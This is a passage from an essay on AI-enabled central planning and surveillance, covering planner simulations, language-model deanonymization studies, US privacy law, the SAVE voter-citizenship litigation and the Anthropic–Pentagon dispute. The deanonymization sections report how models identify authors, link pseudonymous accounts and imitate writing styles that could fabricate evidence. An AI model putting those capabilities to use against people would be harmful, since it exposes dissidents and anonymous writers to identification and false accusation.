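One of their technical goals is to train models with billions of parameters under differential privacy while losing less than 3 per cent of their accuracy. Training adjusts a model in a very large number of small steps. The private version limits how much any one example can affect each step and then adds noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start, and reported that it performed about as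 well as ordinary models from some five years earlier. The guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not to everything one person had written, so the model could still learn a fact that appeared in many passages. Even with much better results, differential privacy would mainly stop models from revealing individual records, since a useful model has to learn general patterns.

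Barez and colleagues also support running AI models on people's own devices, and note that capable open models now work on consumer hardware. Running models locally makes it harder for a company or government to see what people ask or to cut them off. They acknowledge that access to such tools would be unequal and that local authorities could still pressure users.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge the limits of technology. Neither encryption nor differential privacy stops a government from ordering people to install cameras. A camera at the entrance to a meeting hall records who arrives before anyone's phone can encrypt data or add noise. Governments can also ignore the evidence in an audit log and outlaw face-altering software. Such software may stop working whenever a recognition system improves, and it makes individuals responsible for a problem that institutions ought to solve.

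Barez and colleagues argue that even a partial loss of accuracy can make repression more expensive or raise doubts about evidence in court, in reply to the objection that citizens would always lose this contest. If the police scanned a million faces to find a hundred organisers, and protective tools raised the rate of false matches from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the police would have about 10,000 innocent people to rule out instead of 1,000. This would seriously hinder a force that needed officers to check each match and judges to approve each arrest. It would matter less to a government whose AI could check the matches, or one willing to detain everybody on the list.

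## Experiments with AI that sets policy and AI that infers private facts

Both the hopes and the fears about a central AI depend on how well it could choose policies and how much it could learn that people would rather keep private. Researchers have tested both abilities, but only in simulated economies, in games played for small sums, and on collections of online writing.

### A planner that beat the market

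*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two kinds of market in an artificial economy of 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner estimates demand for each product with an error of about 3 per cent, calculates how much each industry has to make, and puts essential goods first. In the ordinary market, firms base their output on the profit they expect, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. The other, a "meta-market", works the same way but has steadier prices and larger buffers against shortage.

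The planner's calculation comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. Industries use one another's products, so total output x has to cover both final demand d and what the industries consume. If the table A lists how much of each product is needed to make one unit of each product, then x = Ax + d, and the planner solves for x. Suppose people want 100 loaves, each loaf takes 0.2 litres of fuel to bake, and refining a litre of fuel uses another 0.1 litres. The bakers need 20 litres, but the refinery has to make 20/0.9, or about 22.2 litres, because it uses some of the fuel itself.

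A separate part of the program scores each result on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. It adds up the losses using 25 different sets of weights, and lower scores are better.

| Arrangement | Average loss, ten main worlds | Average loss, five further worlds | Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 | 8 per cent |
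| Ordinary market | 0.307 | 0.313 | 78 per cent |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 | 67 per cent |

The planner beat the meta-market in all 15 worlds under every set of weights. A search program then looked for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, false data and other problems that would make the planner lose. It found none, but it took only 18 steps in each of five kinds of world.

Fernández Salguero doesn't conclude that planning works better than markets, because the program favours the planner in several ways. It assigns 140 firms to 150 industries at random, so the chance that a given industry gets none is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39 per cent. In a typical world, 61 industries had no firm. Firms can't move into these empty industries, whereas the planner sets a target for every industry. Only the planner uses the table of which industries need which inputs, and it also receives a summary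 of the scattered local knowledge that Hayek thought no centre could collect. Where capacity allows, a built-in rule that the markets lack makes the planner raise essential supplies towards 94 per cent of demand, which the scoring rewards.

The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, which matters more than the planner's other advantages for judging a benevolent ruler. A planner that spied on everyone and refused all appeals would lose no points for it. Fernández Salguero recommends that a later version calculate this score from concrete decisions, such as how closely the planner watches people or whether it rations unfairly.

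The simulation gives better evidence about whether computers can handle the calculations that planning requires. Solving the same kind of equations for 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second. Real planning would involve much harder problems, but the result fits Ova's view that limits on computing power alone no longer rule planning out.

### Taxes set by trial and error

The planner in that simulation follows rules that a programmer wrote. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used a planner that learns its own policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. Four or ten simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Some earn more than others for the same house. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each band of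 income, and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers also learn what earns them the most after tax, so the planner has to learn how they will respond.

The researchers had the AI planner maximise either the workers' average well-being, with more weight on those who earned less, or equality multiplied by output. They compared its taxes with those set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four workers, the planner's taxes scored over 8 per cent higher on the first objective and over 12 per cent higher on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. In a much simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula, which suggests the method works.

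The workers also learned to avoid tax. The AI's schedule charged the highest rates on middle incomes, and skilled workers responded by earning a lot in some years and little in others. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the tax is 40 per cent on income up to 160 coins and 10 per cent on anything above. A worker who earns 160 in each of two years pays 128 in total, while one who earns 20 and then 300 has the same total income but pays 86. Zheng and colleagues did not see this avoidance under US federal rates, which rise with income.

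However, the workers could not hide income from the planner, which saw everything they earned but not how skilled they were. The gains therefore depend on a tax office that can see all income. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use. Which taxes did best also depended on the objective. Saez's formula always beat the US rates on the first objective, but the US rates often won on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking depends on nobody responding in ways the model leaves out.

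### Sharing rules that people voted on

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to win votes rather than to maximise a measure of welfare they had chosen themselves. Four people played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds they received some coins, with one player often getting more than the other three, and decided how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players.

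The researchers began with three familiar rules. Suppose a rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the amount paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

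Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, so contributions fell over time. Paying people according to the amount they contributed preserves the original inequality, and paying them according to the fraction of their money they contributed gave the rich player little reason to contribute.

To find a better rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then let the AI try out rules on these imitation players. The resulting rule was close to the third, except that players got almost nothing back unless they paid in about half of their coins. New groups of people then played under two rules and voted on which to use in a final round. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of 776 votes against equal shares, 61 per cent of 740 against payment by amount, and 54.5 per cent of 1,744 against payment by fraction. Where inequality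 was greatest, it had no reliable lead over payment by fraction. The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 per vote, but 63 per cent of voters preferred the AI's rule to theirs.

When the players started out unequal, a second AI, which had trained on perfectly self-interested imitation players, gave most of the money to the three poor players and neglected the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Overall, 57 per cent of the players preferred the first AI's rule. The poor players could always outvote the rich one by three to one, so the rich player was protected by being able to stop paying in, which would not be possible under a government that can seize property.

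*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up with 4,952 participants in which money replaced votes as the AI's objective. The AI handed out units from a common pool of 200, and each player chose how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, and the game ended early if the pool ran dry. When players received equal amounts, the pool usually collapsed. When they received amounts in proportion to what they had just returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. The AI learned to exclude such players for only one to five rounds and then draw them back in with a generous offer. Its players earned about 150 per cent more than those under the proportional rule.

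The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI. It mixed equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of w = (R/200)²², where R is the number of units in the pool. With 150 units left, w is about 0.002, so the shares depend almost entirely on what players returned. With 190 units, w is about a third. In a final comparison, a retrained version of the AI earned players more money than the simple rule but spread it less equally. The players clearly preferred the simple rule and called it fairer and easier to understand.

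Koster and colleagues explained the simple rule to players in advance but told them only the AI's goal, so part of this preference may be due to the explanation. Even so, players would not have chosen the AI, although it served them well by its own measure. This is some evidence against judging a ruler by measured welfare alone, and it supports Rost's condition that people should be able to assess the reasons for a ruler's decisions.

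### Language models as planners

More recent experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as planners, citizens or both. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small language model play 100 workers with occupations and political opinions, whose incomes and other characteristics were drawn from US census data. Another copy of the model set their taxes. It received the results of earlier policies and the distribution of incomes and satisfaction across the population, but not who earned what. Its taxes raised the workers' total welfare, again weighted towards low earners, 93 per cent above the level under US federal rates. A simple search for better rates, starting from the planner's, reached 114 per cent.

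The comparison makes both look better than they should. Disliking their tax rate could halve a simulated worker's well-being in this test, so much of the gain may have come from setting rates the simulated workers liked. But the planner needed no information about any individual, so withholding personal files from it would not have changed the taxes it set.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year. Some new planners did exceptionally well and others badly. Real voters might behave differently, since the same language model played everyone.

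Other tests have examined the models' own judgement. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that models systematically failed on cases where a policy's real effect was counterintuitive. Stronger models have appeared since, but a model with this weakness is least useful in the cases where officials most need advice. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared models told to act as delegates, who follow what people want, or as trustees, who look after people's long-term interests. The choice of role changed the results on the minimum wage, abortion and healthcare, so whoever assigns the role has a good deal of influence over the policy.

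### Who could refuse

The experiments differ in how much the AI knew and in what the people or simulated people under it could do about its decisions.

| Experiment | Who fixed the objective | What the system could observe | What participants could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Salguero, planner | The program's designer, with randomly drawn weights | Production links, capacities and local conditions; demand with small errors | Nothing |
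| Zheng and colleagues, taxes | The researchers | Incomes and trades, but not skill | They could work less, but not hide income or leave |
| Koster and colleagues, investment game | The researchers, who told the AI to win votes | Each player's coins and contributions | They could keep their coins and vote for another rule |
| Koster and colleagues, common pool | The researchers, who told the AI to maximise earnings | The pool and each player's past returns | They could keep what they received, but had no vote |
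| Karten and colleagues, taxes | The researchers | The spread of incomes and satisfaction; past results | They could work less and, in some runs, replace the planner |

In all five experiments, people outside the game chose the AI's objective and could switch it off. None of the systems could cancel a vote, punish a critic or rewrite its own instructions. They therefore provide some evidence about how well an obedient AI can pursue a given goal, but very little about what its owners would do with political power or what an AI would do if nobody could direct it.

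The human players could also quit by closing the browser, but the results leave this out. In the common-pool study, players dropped out of about 10 per cent of games, and the researchers excluded those games from the analysis. This is normal practice, but players who quit are important evidence about the AI that set the policy.

### Naming the author of an anonymous text

Tests of what AI can infer use real people's writing, and their results are more directly useful to a government. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could name the author of a single text without searching the web or choosing from a list. The 18,677 texts were either private or too recent for the models to have learned during their main training. The largest set contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning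 conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 per cent of the reviews, and four other models did so for between 5 and 49 per cent.

Fable 5.2 also gave the correct username for 31 per cent of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit. Its success rate rose with how much the person had written, from 2 per cent of comments by people who had posted nothing else in the same forum over the previous year to 69 per cent of comments by people with more than 500 posts there.

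The models seem to recognise a combination of subject and style from writing they saw in training. In a small test on 34 research papers, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to name researchers who worked on each paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 per cent of the papers when given keywords, and for 53 per cent when given the title and summary. When asked to name the author from the full text, it succeeded for 76 per cent. Fame also makes reviewers easier to identify. Fable 5.2 identified 76 per cent of the reviews by conference reviewers whose names it rated as most familiar, but none of the reviewers whose names it rated as unfamiliar.

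The error rate matters as much as the success rate to anyone the model might wrongly name. On public writing, a quarter of Fable 5.2's answers had a confidence of at least 25 per cent, and 87 per cent of those were right. If a government ran it on a million similar texts and acted on every such answer, about 32,500 of the 250,000 names would be wrong. If it acted only on answers with at least 80 per cent confidence, about 3,000 names would be wrong. A court might still reject such evidence, but an official choosing whom to watch could find it very useful.

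The price of using AI models does little to protect authors from being identified. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per thousand documents for GPT-6.1 Sol to do the related task of distinguishing human writing from AI writing. Refusals also offer little protection, since the models refused less than 2 per cent of the time when asked to name an author.

Having an AI rewrite a text before posting it helps somewhat. It cut two models' success at identifying the writers of a set of private reviews from about 41 to 15 per cent, but Opus 5.5's success on Reddit fell only from 17 to 10 per cent, and well-known fiction writers remained easy to identify. Deleting old posts doesn't affect models already trained on them. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because the writers publish the texts themselves.

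A model that recognises someone's style can also imitate it. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 166 Reddit users whom it knew well and had already identified from their real comments. For 45 per cent of these users, it later attributed at least one imitation to the intended person. The test didn't check whether the imitations would fool human readers, but it suggests that a government could use the same ability to invent evidence against a critic.

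### Linking accounts to people

Facts scattered across many posts can also identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying to identify a million people would cost a government at most $4 million.

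Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. A smaller test used interviews that Anthropic had edited to protect the participating scientists. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong, although the researchers could not confirm every match.

Lermen and colleagues also tested a method that searches a fixed set of accounts. They gave it 987 professional profiles and had it look for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set it so that nine in ten of its matches were correct, it found about 55 per cent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method. The new method did much worse with little information. Given only what people had said about films in different Reddit forums, it linked 8.5 per cent of users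 at the same level of accuracy. It linked 3 per cent of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Everyone sought in these searches had an account among the candidates. Police looking for an anonymous organiser often can't be sure the organiser has one among theirs, so more of their matches would be wrong.

Re-identification predates language models. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four pairs of place and time could single out 95 per cent of people in mobile-phone records. Those methods required structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Language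 models can work from ordinary conversation, which makes it practical to investigate people who would never have been worth an investigator's time.

### Guessing personal facts

A benefits office may want to know whether a claimant has a lodger, but AI infers facts like this less reliably than it identifies the languages someone uses. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) examined what chatbots could say about people from their conversations. Statements about the languages people used received high scores in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for inferences about where they lived and 45 per cent for inferences about who was in their family.

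Models can also be wrong without showing it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged an author's age in a case that ran against stereotype. Their confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy, and they did not correct the mistake when they explained their reasoning. A single case can't establish a general error rate. But people who don't fit a stereotype are likely to suffer most from a system that relies on one, and they may have to reveal more about themselves to prove its judgement wrong.

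The office could also use what other claimants' records suggest about the widow, as in the lodger survey, and might then guess much better than the models did in these tests.

### From individuals to a whole population

Most of the inference tests involve finding or describing one person at a time. This ability is a serious threat to opposition, because the people who write most in public are the easiest to identify and among the most likely to persuade others. A dissident who has written hundreds of posts under a pseudonym may no longer be anonymous to anyone with access to a good model. Someone who has never posted is much safer from this method.

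Governing a population also requires knowing what people would accept, and models have done less well at predicting that. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) tested them on 3,982 choices that adults in Chile had made between pairs of policy proposals. The models predicted between 53 and 61 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50. Simple statistical methods did better, including one that used only how popular each proposal had been in people's earlier choices, so a ruler could have learned more from an ordinary survey than from these models. At least one of the models, Qwen3-32B, was fairly small, and the strongest current ones might do better.

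We also don't know how well the simulated economies would predict the effects of a real policy. *GPS-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely scored such simulations against what happened. It proposes reconstructing from public records what people knew before a past decision, and testing whether an AI can predict the parts of the policy it has not seen. That would be a harder test than an invented economy, but predicting a government's decision doesn't show whether the decision was good for the people it governed.

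## United States case: privacy law and merged government data, 2025–2026

What an AI system can infer about people depends partly on which records its owner may combine. The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main US law limiting how federal agencies combine personal records. Since early 2025, the government has merged or widened access to several large collections of records, and opponents have sued under that law and others. These cases test how well legal limits on data restrain officials who want to get around them but still answer to courts.

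### The data centre that Congress feared

In the 1960s, social scientists proposed a national data centre that would combine records from many federal agencies to produce better statistics. The economist Carl Kaysen told a Senate committee in 1967 that the centre would have to identify people somehow, probably by Social Security number. The public objected loudly, and congressional hearings effectively ended the plan. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* because it led to the Privacy Act of 1974. Supporters of the Act wanted to make it "legally impossible" for the government to compile a file on each citizen like those in George Orwell's *1984*.

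The Act bars a federal agency from passing a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's consent, except in listed circumstances. One important exception is for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. This is a looser form of purpose limitation than the one in German law, because each agency drafts its own routine uses. The agency must publish them, give the public 30 days to comment and notify Congress, but it doesn't need Congress's approval.

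Agencies must also keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people they describe, and let those people see and correct them. In 1988 Congress required agencies to have a written agreement before matching their records by computer. It also declared that the 1988 law did not authorise a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. This protection is limited, because an agency may find that authority in another statute.

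The Act has further gaps. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, and most of its rules apply only to records that an agency looks up by name or identifying number. Many of these rules might not apply to an AI that searched files for people who fitted a description. The Act also created no independent regulator, so people who think an agency has broken it usually have to sue. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

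### How SAVE came to cover most Americans

SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, began in 1986 as a way to check whether immigrants who applied for public benefits were eligible. For nearly four decades, an official normally entered one person's immigration number, and SAVE searched records held mainly by the immigration authorities. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so officials usually could not use SAVE to check them.

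In an executive order of 25 March 2025, President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs SAVE, to give state and local election officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. He also told the Social Security Administration to open its databases for that purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE on 22 May, without giving the public advance notice.

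The agreement linked SAVE to the Social Security Administration's master file, which holds names, birth dates, birthplaces and citizenship codes for most Americans. Election officials could now search by Social Security number or its last four digits, and upload a whole voter roll at once.

To run a check, a state uploads its voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for matches and returns each voter's citizenship code and whether the person has died. If the state supplied only four digits, DHS receives the full number for its own records. When the result suggests a voter may not be a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal databases and staff review the results. The state then receives either an answer, such as confirmation of citizenship, or a request for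 more information. If SAVE can't confirm citizenship, election officials have to ask the voter for proof.

SAVE compares entries in fixed fields, which doesn't require AI, so the case tests limits on data and provides little evidence about limits on AI. An AI that guessed citizenship from someone's name and travel history would make different mistakes, but its owner would face the same legal question about which agencies may share which files.

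### The wrongly flagged voters

The citizenship codes can be years out of date. Immigrants don't have to tell the Social Security Administration when they become citizens, so those who already had Social Security numbers may still be listed as noncitizens. One Virginia voter tried and failed to correct their record before the November 2025 elections, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The Social Security Administration had warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but might not be current for other uses. This is a practical argument for purpose limitation, apart from privacy, because an agency has little reason to keep data more accurate than its own work requires.

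By September 2026, the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300, according to government figures in Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In Texas it flagged 2,724 of 18 million voters. County officials gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed those who didn't reply in time. About 540 of the 2,724, a fifth, later turned out to be citizens, and officials reinstated them. The state referred 117 of the flagged cases for investigation of possible noncitizen voting, so SAVE had wrongly flagged more than four citizens for each case referred.

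That is only about three wrongly flagged citizens for every 100,000 registered voters, but the mistakes fall mainly on naturalised citizens, who have to prove their citizenship again. The Texas figure may also be too low, because a citizen who moved and never saw the letter could still be missing from the roll. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the flagged voters in Travis County had already proved their citizenship. The groups that sued over SAVE told the Supreme Court in September that the government had not released an overall error rate.

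The officials who ran the SAVE check knew about the outdated codes and went ahead anyway. A defender of SAVE could fairly answer that every list contains errors and that a letter asking for proof is a mild response to an error. With better data, a central check might even spare naturalised citizens some paperwork.

### The ruling of June 2026

The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the League of Women Voters, a civic group that registers voters, sued in September 2025. In November Sooknanan declined to suspend the system because the groups had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through the system. Texas officials cancelled the registrations of some League members who were citizens, so the League could now prove harm.

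On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan set aside the new version of SAVE, ruling that the agencies had broken three laws. The Social Security Act bars officials from disclosing Social Security numbers and related records that they obtain or keep under laws passed since October 1990, and the agencies had exchanged such records. They had broken the Privacy Act by sharing the records and by not following its rules on public notice. They had also acted arbitrarily, which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids.

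DHS's own files damaged its case, because its staff had written in July and September 2025 that the new SAVE was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and that inaccurate Social Security data could cause "incomplete or false results". The agencies had tried to make up for the missing notice by publishing two in October and November, after the first court hearing. Each added a routine use to cover the transfers. The notices invited comments, but the new system took effect immediately and only the new routine uses were delayed, by 30 days. Sooknanan set these notices aside as well.

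The government argued that Congress wanted agencies to break down "information silos", as CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* reported, and that few voters had inaccurate records. It later told the Supreme Court that SAVE disqualifies nobody, since the states decide whom to remove. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected a similar argument, because states react to a SAVE result in predictable ways. I think the appeals court was right, because if one office only supplies a result and another only acts on it, a wronged voter may find that neither accepts responsibility.

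The ruling was clear, but the dispute over what the agencies could do continued. In July the plaintiffs complained, in the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion to Enforce Summary Judgment Order* (2026), that the government was still violating it. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing, and the majority would not grant emergency relief on arguments that no court had properly examined.

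### Section 1373 at the Supreme Court

On 25 September 2026, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the League probably had the right to sue, but thought the government would probably win because of section 1373, part of a 1996 immigration law.

Under section 1373, no government body or official may prohibit or restrict the exchange of information about anyone's citizenship or immigration status with what is now DHS. This applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal, state or local law. The majority reasoned that if nobody may obstruct the exchange, Congress must have authorised DHS to request and receive the information. Otherwise, a Social Security official who received a DHS request would have to break either the Privacy Act by complying or section 1373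 by refusing. The majority thought it improbable that Congress wanted this, and concluded that section 1373 probably overrides confidentiality rules in other laws. DHS must also answer state and local agencies that ask about someone's citizenship, and the majority thought this duty fitted a system like the new SAVE.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, read the section more narrowly, as restraining only entities, officials, persons and agencies. She argued that when Congress forbids a disclosure by statute, the prohibition comes from the statute itself, which section 1373 does not restrain. The majority called this distinction "illusory", since an official who invokes a law to deny a request is still restricting the exchange.

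The majority's best argument is the phrase "any other provision of Federal" law, which suggests that Congress expected section 1373 to conflict with other federal rules and wanted it to prevail. Under Jackson's reading, the section would still have substantial effect, such as overriding city and state policies that forbid staff to share information with immigration officers. That reading also avoids the odd result that Congress cancelled decades of specific confidentiality rules without naming them. The majority's reading would make purpose limitation in American law quite fragile, since one broad clause in an immigration statute could override protections in several other statutes. However, section 1373 covers citizenship and immigration status, and the courts may still have to decide whether that includes the full Social Security numbers and death records that DHS also receives.

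The justices also disagreed about harm. The majority said the June ruling stopped the government from using the programme it considered best for answering states' questions. Jackson objected that her colleagues had weighed only the harm to the government. She wrote that burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" outweighs the government's "nonexistent harm" when it can't do something it probably has no authority to do, in a passage quoted by Stella in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*.

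The stay reflects the Court's prediction of who would win and is not a final judgment. Reichmann, in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, reports that Jackson complained that the Court had interpreted two provisions for the first time without full briefing or oral argument. Under the Supreme Court's order in *No. 26A308* (2026), the stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the justices deal with any request to review that decision. If the League wins the appeal and the justices decline to hear the case, the stay ends automatically and the June ruling takes effect again. The stay was still in force at the end of November 2026.

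The order probably had a limited effect on the elections of 3 November. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, so officials could use SAVE only to look into individual cases. Jackson called this the "bright side" of the order. Homeland Security Newswire's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program* goes further and argues that SAVE is just one more tool for election officials, and that state and federal laws tightly restrict how they use it. In its view, the more serious question is whether Americans are comfortable with a federal citizenship database at all.

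That question extends beyond SAVE. In a second executive order, from March 2026, Trump told the Secretary of Homeland Security to send each state a list of its citizens, as Supreme Court justices noted in *Trump v. California*. In September officials were still working on these lists, which opponents had challenged in court. Reichmann describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration agency within DHS. It combines records that may concern immigrants, including tax, medical and employment records and biometric data such as fingerprints. It also holds millions of Americans' Social Security numbers. This collection would be far more useful to an AI system than a list of citizenship codes.

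### A ruling that came after the access

In another lawsuit, filed in February 2025, federal workers and their unions challenged access to personnel records by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE was a temporary body that Trump created in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut costs. Soon afterwards, the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps these records, gave 20 DOGE agents access to at least 14 of its systems, which held files on tens of millions of past, present and would-be federal employees.

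In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that DOGE's access to OPM employee records was illegal, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. The government said DOGE needed the files to modernise the systems. Cote found that it had not explained why this required information that identified individuals, when earlier modernisation projects had not needed it.

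By then the personnel office had withdrawn the agents' access, many of them had left the government, and DOGE had closed in July. The government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Cote disagreed, reasoning that the same thing could happen again because the executive order that created DOGE also gave related work to a permanent office. She has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want her to order the deletion of any data DOGE extracted.

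A ruling 20 months after the lawsuit began can do little about what the agents have already learned. A court can order people to delete a file, but first somebody has to find every copy. The court can't easily reach lists compiled from the file or AI models trained on it. Compensation is also unlikely to deter officials, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that people can't claim damages under the Privacy Act for distress alone. In that case, a pilot had told the Social Security Administration that he had HIV, and aviation investigators found out by matching its records with theirs. Most of the federal workers whose files DOGE could open have probably lost no money, so they may have nothing to claim.

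The lawsuit achieved more before it reached a final ruling. Cote issued a preliminary order in June 2025, four months after the workers sued, and then made the government disclose what access DOGE agents had and how it was protecting the files. She later criticised the personnel office for apparently timing its improvements to deadlines in the case, and took this as a reason to doubt that the office had really changed. The timing also suggests that officials tightened access because a judge was reviewing their actions.

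### Data that the government buys

Privacy rules for government files are written as if agencies get their information only from the people concerned or from other agencies. But agencies can also buy it from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. For example, a weather app may record where a phone goes and sell those records to a broker. From a few months of records, a buyer can usually tell where the phone's owner sleeps and works, and may also see visits to a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting.

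Warrant rules largely don't cover these purchases. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have distinguished buying records from demanding them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for location data that anyone could buy. Another statute stops phone companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't stop an app from selling similar records to a broker who then sells them to an agency.

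The Privacy Act may not do much to protect bought data either. It can apply once an agency stores the data in its own files and searches those files by name, but an agency that pays to search a broker's database may never create such files.

This weakens every rule about sharing data between agencies. In the earlier example, a rule kept the widow's bank records from the benefits office. If the office could buy a record of her purchases instead, it might notice that she spent more than her benefit and guess that her son was sending money. It would have learned nearly what the bank records would have shown, without breaking the rule.

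In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have banned police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Biden administration had opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That is true, and it is a reason to restrict sales to all buyers. But the buyer's identity also matters, because a foreign government can't arrest people in the United States.

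AI makes bought data more revealing, because it can connect scattered details to a name, as the experiments on anonymous accounts suggest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The use of AI to analyse bought data became a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In talks over its Claude models, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

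The two positions differ widely because agencies can lawfully buy much of this data. Under a promise to stay within the law, the Pentagon could still have used AI to analyse it.

The Pentagon's main public concern was reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. One can also defend the Pentagon's position on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a president but have no say in a company's terms of use. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a seller may decide what it sells, and that Congress had left this use of data almost unregulated.

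On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designations let the Pentagon exclude the company's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts and got opposite results, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes.

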